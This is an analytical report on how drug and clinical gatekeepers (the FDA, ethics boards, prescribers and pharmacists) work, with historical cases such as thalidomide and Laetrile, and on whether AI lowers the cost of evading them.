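# AI and the Evasion of Drug and Clinical Regulation

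## What drug and clinical gatekeepers do, and what going around them means

In most countries nobody may lawfully sell a new medicine until a public authority has examined the evidence that it is safe and works. In the United States that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It is one of several gatekeepers, meaning bodies or professionals whose consent a treatment needs before it reaches people. Others include ethics boards that review research, doctors who prescribe and pharmacies that dispense. Circumvention here means getting treatments to people without a gatekeeper's real consent, which sellers, clinics, researchers and patients have long found ways to do. The question is whether capable artificial intelligence (AI) makes circumvention so easy that gatekeepers stop protecting people, and what governments could usefully do if it does.

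### The gates a new drug passes

A company with a molecule that has worked in mice must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA before giving the molecule to a person. According to the FDA's *Small Business Assistance*, a set of answers for newcomers, the agency normally wants to know at least what the drug does in the body, how poisonous it is to two animal species, and how it affects animals that take it for two weeks to three months.

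The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), still in force with amendments, lets the company start the trial thirty days after the FDA receives the file unless the agency orders a clinical hold. Reviewers can order a hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators lack the training, or if the file contains too little information to judge. They work from what the company sends and do not repeat its experiments. The rules cover almost any test of a drug on people, because giving a drug to even one person counts as an experiment unless the drug is already on the market and the use is ordinary medical practice. If somebody runs such a test without filing, reviewers have nothing to read. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot scheme to speed up this step, in which reviewers look at parts of the file as they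 arrive so that they can find problems before the thirty days begin.

An ethics board must also approve the study. In the United States this is an institutional review board (IRB), which has at least five members and includes both experts and lay people. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Members read the protocol (the plan of the trial) and the consent form, and consider whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. Doctors in private practice need this approval too, and can seek it from a board at a local hospital or university, or from an independent board. The board keeps reviewing the study while it runs, but mostly by reading paperwork that the investigators write.

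The trials usually come in three phases. Phase 1 involves about 20 to 80 people and mainly examines side effects and dose. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and gives the first controlled evidence of whether the drug works against the disease. Phase 3 takes several hundred to several thousand. Throughout the trials, the company has seven days to report any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. It may not promote the drug or sell it commercially. It needs the FDA's written permission to charge participants for its own drug, and it can recover only its direct costs.

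Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it before approval, the chance that none of them dies from it is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%.

To get approval, the company must next show "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from what the statute calls "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA approves a drug for a particular use with a particular label, and it keeps its authority over the drug afterwards. *Access Before Evidence and the Price of the FDA's New Drug Authorities* (Lietzan, 2019) describes how the agency can later demand safety reports, new warnings and further trials, and can penalize companies that don't comply. These powers don't extend to a seller who never applied for approval.

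Inspectors visit the factories to check that they reliably produce the right ingredient at the right strength and purity. They can inspect only the factories they know about. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, a US drug safety group, searched FDA freight data and found 239 shipments of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the ingredients of the best-known weight-loss injections, from unregistered factories that the agency had not inspected (Scientific American, *Compound weight-loss drugs are everywhere. The FDA is cracking down*).

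Once the drug is on sale, a prescriber decides whether it suits the patient. A prescriber in a clinic can examine the patient and read old records, but one working online may have only what the patient types. The pharmacist then checks the prescription, the dose and possible interactions with other medicines, but usually cannot tell how carefully the prescriber assessed the patient. The FDA also regulates how manufacturers and people acting for them advertise prescription drugs. Its rules mostly do not cover praise posted on a forum by someone unconnected to the manufacturer.

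### How the US system arose

Very little of this existed in the early 1930s. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let officials seize drugs that were impure or carried false statements about their ingredients. A false promise of a cure was illegal only if the seller meant to defraud. The FDA historian Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, gives the example of Banbar, a diabetes remedy containing milk sugar and horsetail that some patients took instead of insulin. In court the seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the customers had died of diabetes. The court found no intent to defraud, so the seller won and Banbar stayed on the market until the law changed.

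The change followed a mass poisoning in 1937, which Ballentine (1981) describes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infection. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

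Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and with local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They had legal grounds to seize the product on a technicality, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and inspectors could enter factories. But a company could start selling if the agency had not responded within 60 days. Companies also did not have to prove that a drug worked. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that company doctors would hand out samples and get back letters like "I tried it out on eight patients and they all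 got along fine."

The next overhaul came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the changes. Manufacturers had to prove effectiveness in controlled studies, with participants' informed consent. The FDA had to explicitly approve a new drug before it could go on sale. The amendments also introduced regular factory inspections and binding manufacturing standards, and gave the agency control of prescription-drug advertising.

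Congress made the FDA apply the new effectiveness test to drugs it had already let through on safety alone. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 formulations and judged only 12 percent effective for everything their makers claimed, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. That is a strict measure, since a useful drug with one inflated claim would fail it. Even so, the safety review had let through many unproven claims.

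Europe has a similar sequence of gates, run by different authorities. For many new medicines, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and the European Commission grants an approval that holds across the EU, while national authorities and ethics committees decide on trials. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency handles both trials and approvals, and ethics committees also review trials. Europe differs most from the United States on advertising. The EU and the UK ban advertising prescription medicines to the public, which the United States allows.

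### Compounding, off-label use and the research label

US law leaves three openings in this system that matter a good deal for what people do in practice.

In compounding, a pharmacy makes a drug for particular patients. A child who cannot swallow tablets, for example, may need a liquid that no company sells. Pharmacies compounding under section 503A of the 1938 Act work from individual prescriptions, and state boards generally supervise them. Section 503B covers larger outsourcing facilities, which can produce in bulk without a prescription for each patient and answer partly to the FDA. The FDA does not approve the drugs made under either section or review them for safety, quality or effectiveness. They can differ from approved drugs in something as simple as packaging. Brand-name weight-loss injections come in pre-filled pens, whereas many compounded versions come with a syringe. Joshua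 King, medical director of the Maryland Poison Center, told Scientific American of patients who injected 0.5 millilitres instead of 0.05.

Off-label use means prescribing an approved drug for a disease or age group, or at a dose, that its approval does not cover. The federal rules on drug testing exempt it when it happens in the practice of medicine. By common estimates it accounts for up to a fifth of US prescriptions, and in cancer care it is often the standard treatment. Manufacturers generally may not promote such uses, though US courts have protected some truthful promotion as free speech. Since the FDA has not judged the evidence for an off-label use, the prescriber has to judge it.

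The third opening, for laboratories, lets a supplier ship an unapproved drug for test-tube or animal research if the package carries a warning that ends "Not for use in humans." Sellers often shorten this to "research use only". The label alone does not make a sale lawful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the shipper must also take care to establish that the buyer regularly does such research and will use the drug for it, and must keep records of each shipment for two years. Sellers in a large market for injectable peptides (short chains of amino acids) now rely on the label while selling to people who inject the contents.

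### Evasion, avoidance and deregulation

Evasion is circumvention that breaks the law. GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, are peptide medicines for diabetes and weight loss that require a prescription. Some of the online retailers that sprang up to meet demand, for example, have sold compounded versions to people without one.

The same market also provides an example of avoidance, which stays within the letter of the law. Pharmacies ordinarily may not make what is essentially a copy of a commercially available drug. In 2022 the FDA added semaglutide and tirzepatide to its drug shortage list, which allowed compounders to make them. It removed tirzepatide in December 2024 and semaglutide in February 2025. Many compounders kept making the drugs but added an ingredient, such as a B vitamin, so that the product was a customised medicine rather than a copy. Gina Moore, a pharmacy law expert at the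 University of Colorado, called the benefits of these additives "theoretical".

Courts may have to decide whether a product of this kind is avoidance or evasion. Novo Nordisk, which makes the semaglutide brand Wegovy, sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for unlawful mass production. Hims & Hers called the suit an attack on an established part of pharmacy practice.

Deregulation is different in kind, because the gatekeeper consents to it. For decades the FDA by default asked for two convincing trials before approving a drug, although since 1997 the statute has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. Makary was then FDA commissioner, and Prasad was also a senior official there. The FDA issued draft guidance in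 June, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) analyses it in detail. Former FDA officials interviewed by Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

At the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial and a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two. If one candidate in ten works, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, about a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial would be useless, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those that pass two. The confirmatory evidence, such as results from similar drugs or in a related disease, has to make up for that difference. In the draft, the FDA accepts that the usual threshold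 may be too lenient for a drug that looked unlikely to work before the trial.

There can still be good reasons to relax a gatekeeper's requirements. Lietzan distinguishes the error of approving a bad drug from that of rejecting a good one, and points out that asking for more evidence reduces both but makes patients wait. She defends the approval system overall but does not claim that it strikes the right balance between evidence and speed.

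She also describes a situation that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. In 2019, thousands of prescription drugs were on the US market without FDA approval, and many had been there for half a century or more. Selling them was unlawful, so it counts as evasion, but the FDA knew about it. The agency lacked the staff and money to pursue every product, so it concentrated on those that posed health problems.

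### What AI brings to this

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. An AI agent is an LLM with tools that let it search the web, run programs, fill in forms and send messages in pursuit of a goal. As of late 2026, the best agents can work for hours with only occasional human direction. They can review a scientific literature, build and run a website, or draft a technical application and revise it in response to objections.

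AI systems also help to design drugs. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* discusses a model that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, presented as a way to design drugs ten times faster. In it, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue that AI does little to shorten the work of proving that a medicine helps patients. If they are right, promising but untested molecules will accumulate at this stage, the slowest in the process, and the temptation to bypass it will grow.

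Gatekeepers do much of their work by reading documents such as trial protocols, product labels and patients' answers to online questionnaires. Writing convincing ones used to take time and often professional help, but an LLM can draft them in minutes. Making and shipping a drug still takes equipment, materials and usually other people.

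## How the cost of evasion decides what a gatekeeper can prevent

A gatekeeper can stop a treatment only if the people behind it need something from the gatekeeper, such as a permit, a prescription or a signature. How much the gatekeeper can prevent depends on how difficult and risky it is to proceed without what the gatekeeper controls. Legal scholars worked out much of this reasoning for company fraud, and most of it applies to medicines.

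### When a third party can block wrongdoing

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalize people who are not the main wrongdoers but could prevent the misconduct. For example, an accountant can stop a fraudulent sale of shares by refusing to sign off the company's books, because the sale requires an audit. Kraakman set four conditions for making such gatekeepers liable. Ordinary penalties must be failing to deter the wrongdoers. The gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to step in. They must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. And the law must be able to get them to look for it at a reasonable cost.

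The hard part of controlling access to medicines is making gatekeepers reliable. Someone whom one gatekeeper turns away can look for a laxer one, and this search gets easier as each attempt takes less work. Suppose that 2% of gatekeepers of some type would approve almost anything, and that an applicant cannot tell which they are. An applicant who approaches 100 of them at random has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of finding at least one. Few people would prepare 100 applications by hand, but if software prepares them, the main obstacles left are fees and the risk that gatekeepers share information about applicants.

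Some wrongdoers don't need a gatekeeper's cooperation. Darrow (2014), in *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*, applied Kraakman's theory to drugs and found that doctors and insurers fit it awkwardly. An accountant withholds something the company needs, whereas a doctor who won't prescribe or an insurer who won't pay withholds the customers, whom Darrow calls "victims". A seller who can reach patients directly loses little when a doctor refuses. Similarly, the FDA's power to refuse approval matters most to companies that want to sell openly through pharmacies and insurers.

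Darrow was writing about lawfully sold drugs that barely work, which pass all these gatekeepers without anyone evading them. Doctors are short of time, and patients ask for drugs they have seen advertised. The trial results are in section 14 of the package insert, but many doctors learn about new drugs from company sales representatives instead. Evasion therefore weakens a system that already lets through many drugs of little benefit.

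Several imperfect gatekeepers can together provide strong protection if they fail independently. Suppose a treatment must pass three gatekeepers, and each stops 80% of bad treatments. Together they let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%, of bad treatments. But *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article on business transactions, extends gatekeeper theory to cases where each gatekeeper's power to deter fraud depends on the others. In medicine, a pharmacist usually assumes that the prescriber assessed the patient properly, and an ethics board may read the same protocol as the FDA. If any document that deceives one gatekeeper also deceives the other two, the three together stop no more than one would alone, and 20% of bad treatments get through.

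### A simple model of the decision

Since the economist Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, economists have modelled lawbreaking as a comparison of gains with expected costs. On that view, a seller, clinic or patient goes around a gatekeeper when

B > c + pF

where B is the benefit to that person, c is the cost of doing it, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. Avoidance breaks no law, so pF drops out and only c stands in the way. F also varies from person to person. A doctor can lose a licence and a career, whereas the owner of an anonymous website can close it and open another.

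Sellers leave harm to patients out of their calculations unless a court makes them pay for it, which is one reason to have gatekeepers. Patients who treat themselves bear the harm but may badly misjudge it.

The cost c has several parts, and AI affects them unequally. In the invented figures below, AI cuts the cost of knowledge and design by 90% and the cost of reaching buyers by 80%, and leaves the other parts unchanged.

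| Part of the cost | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20 | 2 |
| Design | 30 | 3 |
| Manufacture | 25 | 25 |
| Paperwork | 10 | 10 |
| Reaching buyers | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 43 |

Assuming that the cost of paperwork stays the same favors the gatekeepers, since LLMs draft documents well. If that cost also fell by 90%, the total would be 34. However good the AI becomes, the total cannot fall below 25 unless manufacture also gets cheaper. Manufacture was a quarter of the original cost and is well over half of the new one, so anything that makes manufacture harder to obtain now matters more than before.

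If the chance of being caught is 10% and the penalty is 300, the expected penalty, pF, is 30. With this added to the cost of evasion, circumvention without AI is worthwhile only for people who expect to gain more than 130. With AI, the threshold is 73. To bring it back to 130, the authorities would have to raise the expected penalty from 30 to 87, for instance by catching 29% of violators instead of 10%.

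The number of people who cross over depends on how many have benefits between 73 and 130, which may be very few, and on how much costs actually fall. Researchers measure one part of that fall as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they had before.

The table also assumes that money can buy every part. If nobody will make the product at any price, the entry for manufacture is in effect infinite, and making the other parts cheaper changes nothing. A treatment made from a patient's own cells in a sterile facility comes close to this case for somebody working alone. Peptides are at the other extreme, because factories already make them in bulk and ship them abroad. AI should therefore make the most difference where somebody already sells the physical product and the buyer or reseller lacks only knowledge or customers.

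### Why more violators make each one safer

A violator's chance of being caught depends on how many violators there are and how many cases the agency can pursue. If an agency can pursue 100 cases a year and there are 1,000 violators, each faces a chance of about 10%. If the number of violators doubles and the agency's staff stays the same, the chance halves. That lowers the expected penalty, which leads more people to break the rules.

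Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3,600 people could go around a gatekeeper, with benefits spread evenly between 0 and 180. Without AI, the 1,000 people whose benefits exceed the threshold of 130 go ahead. After costs fall, that number would rise to 2,140 if the chance of being caught stayed at 10%. But the agency still brings only 100 cases, so the chance falls below 5%, which lowers the threshold and leads more people to join. The number of violators settles at 2,500, each with a 4% chance of being caught, even though the agency is as diligent as before.

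Real agencies do not choose cases at random, and one that targets the largest sellers can protect more patients with the same 100 cases. But staff face the same pressure without AI, which is why the FDA leaves many unapproved prescription drugs alone.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that governments approve the most advanced AI models before release, as the FDA does with drugs. It argues this could work partly because such models take a very large investment to build, so regulators would have few to watch. The expense of developing a drug has similarly kept the number of developers small enough for reviewers and inspectors to know most of them. Nobody designed this protection, and it weakens if drug development gets cheap.

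### What gets through when a gate fails

When a gatekeeper fails, the harm depends on what it was holding back. The best evidence on this comes from drugs that went through trials. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used records on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. It estimated that 13.8% of programmes that entered trials won approval, counting each pairing of one drug with one disease as a programme. For cancer drugs the figure was 3.4%. An older method, which multiplies the success rates of the separate phases, gave 6.9% overall. The difference may come from how the paper filled in trials missing from the records.

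Newer estimates fall on both sides of 10%. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) studied 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022. The companies' approval rates averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% to 23%. A drug counted as a success once it was approved for any disease, even if it failed in others. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. In those data, 47% of programmes get through Phase 1, and only 28% of those get through Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works.

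Companies drop some drugs because they would not make enough money, so not every failed drug is a bad one. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 publications going back to the 1960s and found that about 91% of drugs entering trials in the 2010s failed. Across the whole period, about 77% of failures had biological causes, mostly that the drug was unsafe or did not work well enough. Several of the paper's authors belong to organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict poorly, but their failure rate is close to Norstella's. Multiplying the two averages suggests that roughly 70 of every 100 drugs that enter trials turn out to have something biologically wrong with them.

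Many of those 70 would not poison anyone, but Lietzan points out that a useless drug can also do harm by delaying treatment that works.

These rates don't apply directly to drugs that people sell or take outside the system. A copy of an approved drug contains an ingredient that has already passed its trials, so the main danger is a wrong dose or a contaminated vial. A newly invented molecule is much less likely to succeed than a drug entering trials, because companies give people only the drugs that did well in the laboratory and in animals. Wong and colleagues mention a commonly quoted success rate of 1% to 3% for drugs counted from an earlier stage.

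AI may be helping companies to find drugs that people can tolerate, but there is no sign yet that those drugs are more likely to treat the disease. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a comparison among small drug companies over three years. Programmes that used AI passed Phase 1 75% of the time, well above the rate for similar programmes without it. They did about as well as the others in Phase 2, the stage at which most drugs fail. The group was small, and too few programmes had reached the end of Phase 3 to compare results there. Someone who takes an AI-designed drug that hasn't been through trials would therefore still run the risk that it doesn't work.

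When a gatekeeper fails to stop the sale of an unapproved treatment, the treatment may also never be tested. Lietzan's main example is the transfer of stool from healthy donors to patients with *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous gut infection. By 2019 doctors had been doing this for nearly a decade, and a stool bank was shipping the material around the United States without FDA approval, which the agency largely tolerated. Companies developing tested versions had to invest hundreds of millions of dollars and then perhaps compete with a cheap product that had not gone through the approval process. Lietzan argues that companies run trials because approval brings a temporary monopoly, which is worth less if unapproved sellers take the customers.

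### What waiting costs

The same example is a good argument against strict gates. Doctors reported cure rates as high as 100% for stool transfers, against an infection that Lietzan says may kill 100,000 people a year in the United States. Patients would have been much worse off if everyone had waited for a company to finish its trials. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, each month of delay leads to about 83 deaths.

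The best-known attempt to measure such losses is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 amendments, which added a test of effectiveness. From the pattern of earlier years, he estimated that about 40 new drugs a year would have reached the market without the amendments. The actual number was about 16. If the missing drugs would have been mostly useless, he reasoned, doctors before 1962 should have tried many new drugs and given them up after finding them ineffective. He found little sign of this in the sales figures, and concluded that the amendments had cost patients more than they saved.

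Critics have disputed each step. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with the United Kingdom and found that research productivity had dropped in both, but further in the United States. They attributed part of the difference to regulation. A simple count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure.

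Peltzman's use of sales figures seems the weakest part of his analysis. It works only if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug helps, and Darrow gives many reasons to doubt that they can. The FDA also found many unproven claims when it reviewed pre-1962 drugs, which is another reason for doubt. Peltzman was probably right that the amendments kept some useful drugs from patients, but his method cannot show that the losses outweighed the gains.

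Scholars remain divided along similar lines. According to a summary on LexBlog, David Simon's forthcoming *Gatekeeping Drugs* contrasts public-health scholars, who mostly want a strong gatekeeper and high standards of evidence, with pro-market scholars, who think these hold back innovation and endanger health. Simon thinks the existing system for reimbursing some unapproved uses of approved drugs offers a way to reconcile the two views. Lietzan notes that lawmakers can balance evidence and speed differently in different cases, for example by putting speed first when a patient is about to die.

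Circumvention isn't necessarily a good remedy, even if the delay is far too long. A regulator that loosens its rules can still require side-effect reports and further trials. When people go around the regulator, patients get the drug sooner, but usually nobody collects the results, so later patients can't learn from them.

### Will institutions slow AI down or become optional?

The model leaves out any delay between a fall in the cost of expertise and its effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect a long delay. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slower adoption of those products by people and organizations. Adoption is slow, they argue, in areas where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*,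 a summary of their argument, cites a hospital tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which performed poorly in practice. Many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

This argument is about adoption, so better models do not refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that they might have misunderstood the argument if they had come to accept it because they were disappointed with GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a sharper objection. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

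For drug regulation, it matters more who is slow to adopt AI. Hospitals move slowly because they have safety committees, insurers and lawyers, and because regulators watch them. An unlicensed seller has none of these constraints. The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mainly slow people who stay inside the institutions, so AI could spread faster among those who go around them. A law professor writing on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, also notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI.

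When AI makes expertise cheap, it also removes the need for people who might have refused to help. Someone who wanted to sell an untested drug used to need a chemist, a copywriter and perhaps a doctor, any of whom could have said no or called the authorities. In Kraakman's terms, they were gatekeepers, even if no law had appointed them. An AI system that does their work acts as a gatekeeper only if its developer has trained it to refuse, and a user it refuses can try another system.

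Still, a seller cannot easily replace many institutions with software. Somebody must make the drug, carry it across borders and process the payments, and buyers must trust a stranger to supply something they will inject. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about medicine, such obstacles will be largely why. Similarly, in the cost table, the part that AI left untouched came to dominate the total.

### Cheaper compliance and cheaper detection

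AI also makes it easier to obey the rules. A small company that could not afford consultants can use an LLM to draft its trial application, and some companies that would have evaded the FDA may decide to apply instead. But most of the time and money goes on the trials themselves, so skipping them still saves far more than better paperwork does. According to Roland, total development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade, partly because trials were slow to enrol participants.

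Regulators can use the same tools. The FDA is already changing how it uses AI, and Japan's drug regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer and published a plan for using AI in its work. Software that scans thousands of websites for illegal claims could let an agency open many more cases. In the invented example, an agency that used AI to pursue 250 cases a year instead of 100 would reduce the number of violators from 2,500 to about 1,980, which is still nearly twice as many as before costs fell.

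Raising the number of cases that far would also take more than software. The FDA can easily write a warning letter publicly telling a firm that it is breaking the law, but the letter carries no penalty by itself. To impose a penalty, officials have to test the product, identify the website's owner, who may live in another country, and persuade a court.

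## Documented cases: sellers who kept drugs outside approval

Long before AI, sellers in the United States supplied unapproved drugs to very large numbers of people. In four of the best-documented cases, they presented the drug as something that did not need FDA approval: an experimental medicine, a vitamin, a food supplement or a pharmacy's own preparation.

### Thalidomide as an experimental drug

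In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey recalled in an oral history for the FDA that her supervisors gave it to a newcomer because they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill. She found that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. She and two colleagues told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and Merrell's later submissions did not satisfy them either. Early in 1961 she read in a British journal that some long-term users had developed painful nerve damage. This led her to ask what the drug might do to a fetus, and Merrell had almost no data on that.

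Kelsey's objections kept Kevadon out of pharmacies, but the law then let a company send an unapproved drug to doctors for testing without first asking the FDA. Merrell gave Kelsey a list of 30 or 40 investigators, but it had supplied 1,231 doctors, as Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported in 1962. According to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, no experimental drug had previously gone to more than 200 US doctors. Merrell told many of the doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much about records. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a history on a survivors' website, quotes an internal FDA memo from October 1962 that describes a "physician's sample promotion scheme rather than a bonafide investigational program".

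By late August 1962 the FDA had traced nearly 20,000 patients. They included 3,760 women of childbearing age, of whom 624 had been pregnant when they took thalidomide, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives a lower figure of at least 207 pregnant women. The FDA eventually counted 17 affected births. In about half, the mother had obtained the drug abroad.

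Seventeen is probably too low. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book on the episode, has found about 100 people still living who she believes were harmed. If 40% of affected babies died in infancy, as the survivors' history estimates, 100 survivors imply about 167 births, or more than a quarter of the 624 known pregnancies. Thalidomide causes these defects only during a few weeks of early pregnancy, so that share is hard to believe unless many more pregnant women took the drug than the FDA found. They may well have, since more than a third of the doctors the FDA interviewed had not gone back to their patients, and some no longer knew who had taken the pills. But Kelsey thought there were probably not many more cases, and pointed out that similar defects have other causes. Few of the survivors can prove what their mothers took. Jean Grover, born in Cincinnati in 1962 with severely shortened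 arms and legs, says her mother's doctor asked whether her mother had got thalidomide in Canada or Europe. The only pills her mother remembered were ones the same doctor had given her, which she had thought were vitamins.

The secrecy also delayed the warning. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell wrote to only 37 US doctors when the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961. Kelsey assumed these were all the doctors who had the drug, and the FDA did not ask for the full list until April 1962. Secrecy misled the German scientist H. Weicker too. He wrote to US hospitals looking for similar births and found a cluster only in Cincinnati. Because he believed thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, he took a cluster in one city as evidence that the drug was not the cause.

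Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide still prevented most of the harm, because Merrell's free samples reached far fewer people than pharmacy sales would have. Helen Taussig, a Johns Hopkins heart specialist who investigated the epidemic in Europe, estimated that as many as 6,000 babies had been affected in Germany. West Germany had less than a third of the US population, so the same rate in the United States would have meant close to 20,000 affected babies.

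Congress and the FDA closed this route in 1962 and 1963 by introducing the investigational new drug application, which had to name the investigators. The investigators had to keep proper records. Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement that patients consent after learning that doctors did not have to tell them a drug was experimental. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Merrell.

### Laetrile as a vitamin

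Laetrile is a form of amygdalin, a substance in apricot pits and bitter almonds that can break down into cyanide. Its best-known promoter, Ernst Krebs Jr., called it "vitamin B17" and claimed that cancer was caused by a deficiency of it. The name also had a legal advantage, because a vitamin sold as food did not need approval as a drug. The FDA did not accept that classification. According to Time's *Debate over Laetrile*, the agency refused to allow interstate shipments in 1963, and more than 2,500 American cancer patients then went to Tijuana, Mexico, for treatment.

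In 1970 one of laetrile's supporters, the McNaughton Foundation of California, applied to the FDA to test it on people. According to an FDA consumer memo (1975), the agency first let the study proceed and then stopped it, and an independent committee of cancer experts found too little evidence to justify human tests. A San Diego grand jury later indicted the foundation's organizer, Andrew McNaughton, and 15 other people over a smuggling operation that, according to Time's *Laetrile Crackdown*, supplied some 10,000 patients a day.

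Supporters had more success in state legislatures. More than 20 states legalized Laetrile during the 1970s, and by 1978 more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken it, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Laetrile/Amygdalin (PDQ®)*. But a state could not legalize shipments from outside its borders, so patients in those states often still depended on smugglers or a court order.

Patients therefore sued. In *Rutherford v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that the legal tests of safety and effectiveness had "no reasonable application" to people dying of cancer. The argument is appealing because such patients seem to have little to lose. In *Laetrile*, Rosen and Shorr (1979) thought that the lower courts had let emotion override reason, and worried that political pressure would weaken the effectiveness requirement for all drugs. Later that year the U.S. Supreme Court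 unanimously reversed the decision, finding that the law made no exception for the terminally ill. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that a drug is unsafe, even for a dying patient, if its likely benefit does not make up for the harm it may do.

Researchers tested Laetrile properly only after tens of thousands of people had taken it. In 1978 the National Cancer Institute asked practitioners for cases in which it had worked. They sent 93, of which 67 contained enough information to judge, and an expert panel found that tumours had shrunk or disappeared in six. The institute thought this was enough to justify trials, although six is a tiny number among 70,000 patients and some of the six may have had other treatment as well.

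*A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer* (Moertel, Fleming and colleagues, 1982) reports the main trial, in which 178 patients received injections for 21 days and then tablets, along with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that Laetrile practitioners recommended. Of the 175 patients whom the researchers could assess, one had a partial response, which lasted ten weeks. In just over half, the cancer had measurably grown by the end of the injections. Seven months later it had progressed in all the patients. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that Laetrile slightly slowed the disease, but it could have detected the dramatic recoveries that promoters described. CAM-Cancer reports that a later review found no randomized trials.

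A fifth of the patients in the trial said their symptoms had eased at some point, even though the drug was not working. If the same was true of the 70,000, about 14,000 people could have honestly told others that Laetrile had helped them.

Some patients in the trial developed symptoms of cyanide poisoning or had near-lethal levels of cyanide in their blood. Injected Laetrile releases little cyanide, but gut bacteria break down swallowed Laetrile and release more. The tablets, which patients could take at home like a vitamin, were therefore more dangerous. Some common foods make the poisoning worse. In *Laetrile toxicity studies in dogs*, researchers fed ten dogs Laetrile and sweet almonds, and six died of cyanide poisoning. The institute also describes Mexican products with wrong labels or bacterial contamination.

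Nobody knows how many people gave up effective treatment to take Laetrile. In one well-known case, the parents of Chad Green, a small boy with leukaemia, took him to Mexico after a Massachusetts court had ordered chemotherapy. He died in Tijuana in 1979, according to Chemistry World.

Laetrile use fell sharply afterwards. The National Cancer Institute credits the Supreme Court's decision, but the trial results came less than three years later, so their effects are hard to separate. The Mexican clinics were always outside the court's jurisdiction, and some still offer Laetrile.

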